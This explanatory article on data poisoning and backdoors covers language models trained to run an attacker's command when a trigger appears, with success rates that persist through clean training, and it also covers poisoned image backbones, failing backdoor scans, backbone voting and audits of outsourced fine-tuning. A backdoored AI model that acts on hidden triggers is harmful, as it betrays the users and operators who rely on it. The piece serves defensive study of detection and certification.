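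One kind of trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the model will read it. The other was ordinary text that could appear in a normal request. These are the shares of test prompts on which the model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, after all the clean training:

| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
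| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rates look high because one success in 32 attempts is enough to count. For the largest model, a rate of 92.7% implies an average success rate of at least about 8% per attempt, which is still serious for a system that handles thousands of requests. That model's rate was already 92.0% after the supervised stage, and preference tuning and reinforcement learning barely changed it.

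On ordinary command prompts without a trigger, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command, and they scored about as well as clean models on standard tests. Hu and colleagues conclude that such tests don't reveal the backdoor. They poisoned 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, which is about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so a complex behaviour may need far more poison. The attack still sometimes succeeded on the largest model when the poison fell to 0.0005% of the data, about 500,000 tokens.

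Clean training does sometimes remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the supervised fine-tuning data gave an attack success rate above 90%, and clean preference tuning then deactivated the backdoor in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. This backdoor may have been easier to remove than the one in Hu and colleagues' models because it entered after pretraining. But the backdoored behaviours also differed, so the two experiments don't isolate the cause.

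### When one source feeds both stages

Pretraining and fine-tuning data can come from the same source. Suppose a stranger adds 1,000 doctored eye photographs to a public collection, and a supplier pretrains a backbone on all of them. The clinic then fine-tunes that backbone on data that happens to include 10 of the photographs, and certifies its model against substitution with n = 10. The certificate covers the 10 photographs used in fine-tuning, but not the effect of the 1,000 on the backbone.

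Let φ₀ be the backbone the supplier would have produced without the doctored photographs, and D₀ the clinic's data with clean photographs in their place. The real backbone is φ̃ and the real data is D̃. For a certified stable prediction, the clinic knows that

$$F(x;\, \tilde{\varphi},\, \tilde{D}) = F(x;\, \tilde{\varphi},\, D_0)$$

The certificate doesn't establish that the answer also equals F(x; φ₀, D₀), which is what the answer would have been if the stranger had done nothing, because the stranger changed the backbone too. The earlier statement that a certified stable prediction is the one clean data would have produced therefore holds only for a fixed backbone.

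The attacker still can't use pretraining to make the certificate false. Suppose the poisoned backbone produces features for which changing two labels is enough to alter a prediction. The certifier computes the radius from those same features, so a sound method will give a radius of at most one, and the clinic would see a weaker certificate than it expected.

It is uncertain how much of a shared source an attacker could alter. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of a widely used pretraining dataset. That is more than the 0.1% in Hu and colleagues' main experiments. A clinic can reduce the overlap between pretraining and fine-tuning data by choosing a backbone released before the public collection existed, or by leaving that collection out of the fine-tuning data.

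### What freezing does guarantee

The backbone is frozen during fine-tuning, so poisoned fine-tuning data can't alter it. Any damage from the clinic's data has to be in the head, which the clinic can replace in minutes. If the clinic discovers poisoned data after deployment, it can keep the backbone and the stored features for the clean photographs.

To confirm that the backbone didn't change, the clinic can compute a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of its weights before and after training. If the hashes match, the weights are the same for all practical purposes. The hash should also cover the running averages in batch normalization layers, since common training software can update them even when the weights are frozen. A clinic that trains on stored features should hash those as well.

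If the backbone is clean, freezing it may also make backdoors harder to plant through the fine-tuning data. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a simple model in which a frozen feature responds to one random direction in the input. The feature can help detect a trigger only if the trigger overlaps with that direction. The average squared overlap is T²/d, where T is the size of the trigger and d is the number of input values. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input values, so the typical overlap is about 1/388 of the trigger's size.

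Pretrained features aren't random, however. They respond to shapes and textures, and a visible mark may affect many of them. The label-only backdoor described at the start worked on a frozen vision transformer.

### Provenance and backdoor scans

The clinic can compare the hash of its copy of the backbone with the hash published by the original supplier. This would catch a copy altered by a third party, provided the clinic gets the published hash from somewhere the third party doesn't control. It wouldn't catch a backdoor that the supplier planted or that came from poisoned pretraining data, because the hashes would match.

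Scanning looks for the backdoor itself. Jia and colleagues tried two detectors on classifiers built from their altered backbones, and neither detected the backdoor. When they adapted one of them to examine the backbone directly, its accuracy was low. They also tried PatchGuard, which provably protects against small patches on an image, but its guarantees were insufficient against their trigger.

Newer scans have not solved this problem. *Poison-then-Hide* tested seven defences, and six either failed to remove the backdoor reliably or removed it only with a substantial loss of ordinary accuracy. The seventh detected and removed the backdoor, but it works only with CLIP models.

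*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) feeds artificial feature vectors into the head to expose a backdoor. A method that examines only the head couldn't detect the tampering in the worked example, because the head is identical whether or not somebody tampered with the backbone.

Some scans for language models need a trusted reference. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines a suspect model's weights without running it, but the auditor also needs the base model it came from and a few ordinary fine-tuned versions of that base. This suits someone who receives a fine-tuned model from a stranger, but if the base model itself is the suspect, the auditor has no clean version to compare it with.

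Another approach learns from known backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) starts with three of them, keeps the internal features that at least two share, and tests these features on other backdoors. This could work well if most backdoors use similar features, but an attacker could try to build one that doesn't. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) aims to train clean models when the pretrained backbone and the new data may each contain a backdoor.

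A scan can give the clinic a reason to reject a backbone. If it finds nothing, the backbone may still contain a backdoor of a kind the scan misses.

### Voting across backbones

The clinic could also apply partition voting to the backbones. It would get m backbones from different suppliers, train a head on each with the same photographs, and take a majority vote. The arithmetic below is an original derivation and assumes that at most b of the backbones are compromised.

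For a given photograph, let S be the number of heads that vote for the winning answer and whose votes are certified stable against n poisoned training examples. Some of those votes may come from compromised backbones, but at most b of them. At least S − b votes for the winner would therefore remain if the clinic had used clean backbones and clean data. The winner keeps its majority if

$$2(S - b) > m$$

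With five backbones, four stable votes for "disease" and b = 1, at least three votes out of five stay with "disease", so the answer is safe. The table gives the smallest S that works:

| Backbones | One compromised | Two compromised | Three compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | not possible | not possible |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | not possible |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

This certificate covers changes to the backbone as well as the training data. The clinic doesn't need to know which backbones are compromised or what the triggers look like. Training takes little compute because each backbone needs only one pass over the photographs and one head, but the clinic has to run every backbone on each new patient's photograph.

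The weak point is the assumption about b. Suppose each of the three backbones has a 5% chance of being compromised. If the compromises are independent, the chance that at least two backbones are compromised is about 0.7%. If all three are compromised together because their suppliers pretrained on the same poisoned web pages, that chance stays at 5% and the vote adds no protection. Getting the backbones from different companies isn't good evidence of independence, so the clinic would need to know what data each supplier used.

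The vote also loses accuracy if the extra backbones are worse than the best one, and certified accuracy falls when they disagree. The vote doesn't protect against ordinary adversarial inputs either, because one edited photograph can mislead several uncompromised backbones. With language models, adapters on different base models would have to vote on words or phrases rather than tokens, because the models may split text differently.

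### Proofs that the fine-tuning ran as declared

A clinic that rents a cloud service for fine-tuning also has to worry about whether the service did what it promised. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an audit system called AFTUNE. The service divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps, and gives the client hashes of the numbers at each block's boundary. Afterwards, the client picks blocks at random and has them recomputed inside trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that the service can't tamper with.

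The chance of catching a cheat depends on what share of the blocks the service altered. If it altered 1% of them, checking 100 random blocks would catch it about 63% of the time, and checking 300 would catch it about 95%. If it altered only 0.1%, checking 100 would catch it about 10% of the time.

AFTUNE assumes the base model's hash is known and trusted, and it takes the client's dataset as given. Its guarantee that no data poisoning occurred therefore covers only poisoning by the service. If a contractor mislabelled photographs before a clinic uploaded them, every recomputed block would still match.

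Cryptographic proofs can check the calculation without trusted hardware. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Its proofs cover the forward pass, backward pass and weight updates of LoRA training, and its tests include language models with up to 13 billion parameters.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also ties the proof to a public starting model and a record of the data, so the service can't secretly use a different model or different data. The paper reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per training step for LoRA at ranks 8 and 16. At that speed, proving a thousand steps one after another would take roughly five to nine hours, although checking the finished proof takes less than a fifth of a second.

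These systems establish that running a stated computation on a stated backbone and dataset produced a stated result, but not that the backbone or dataset was clean. A backdoored backbone or a dataset with 250 poisoned examples still has a valid hash.

They are still useful alongside a poisoning certificate, which assumes that training followed a particular procedure, data order and starting point. If the clinic trains its own head, it can check this by running the training again. If somebody else did the training, a proof or an audit can spare the clinic from taking this on trust. The same kind of proof could in principle cover the certificate's own calculation, so that a hospital receiving the model wouldn't have to repeat it.
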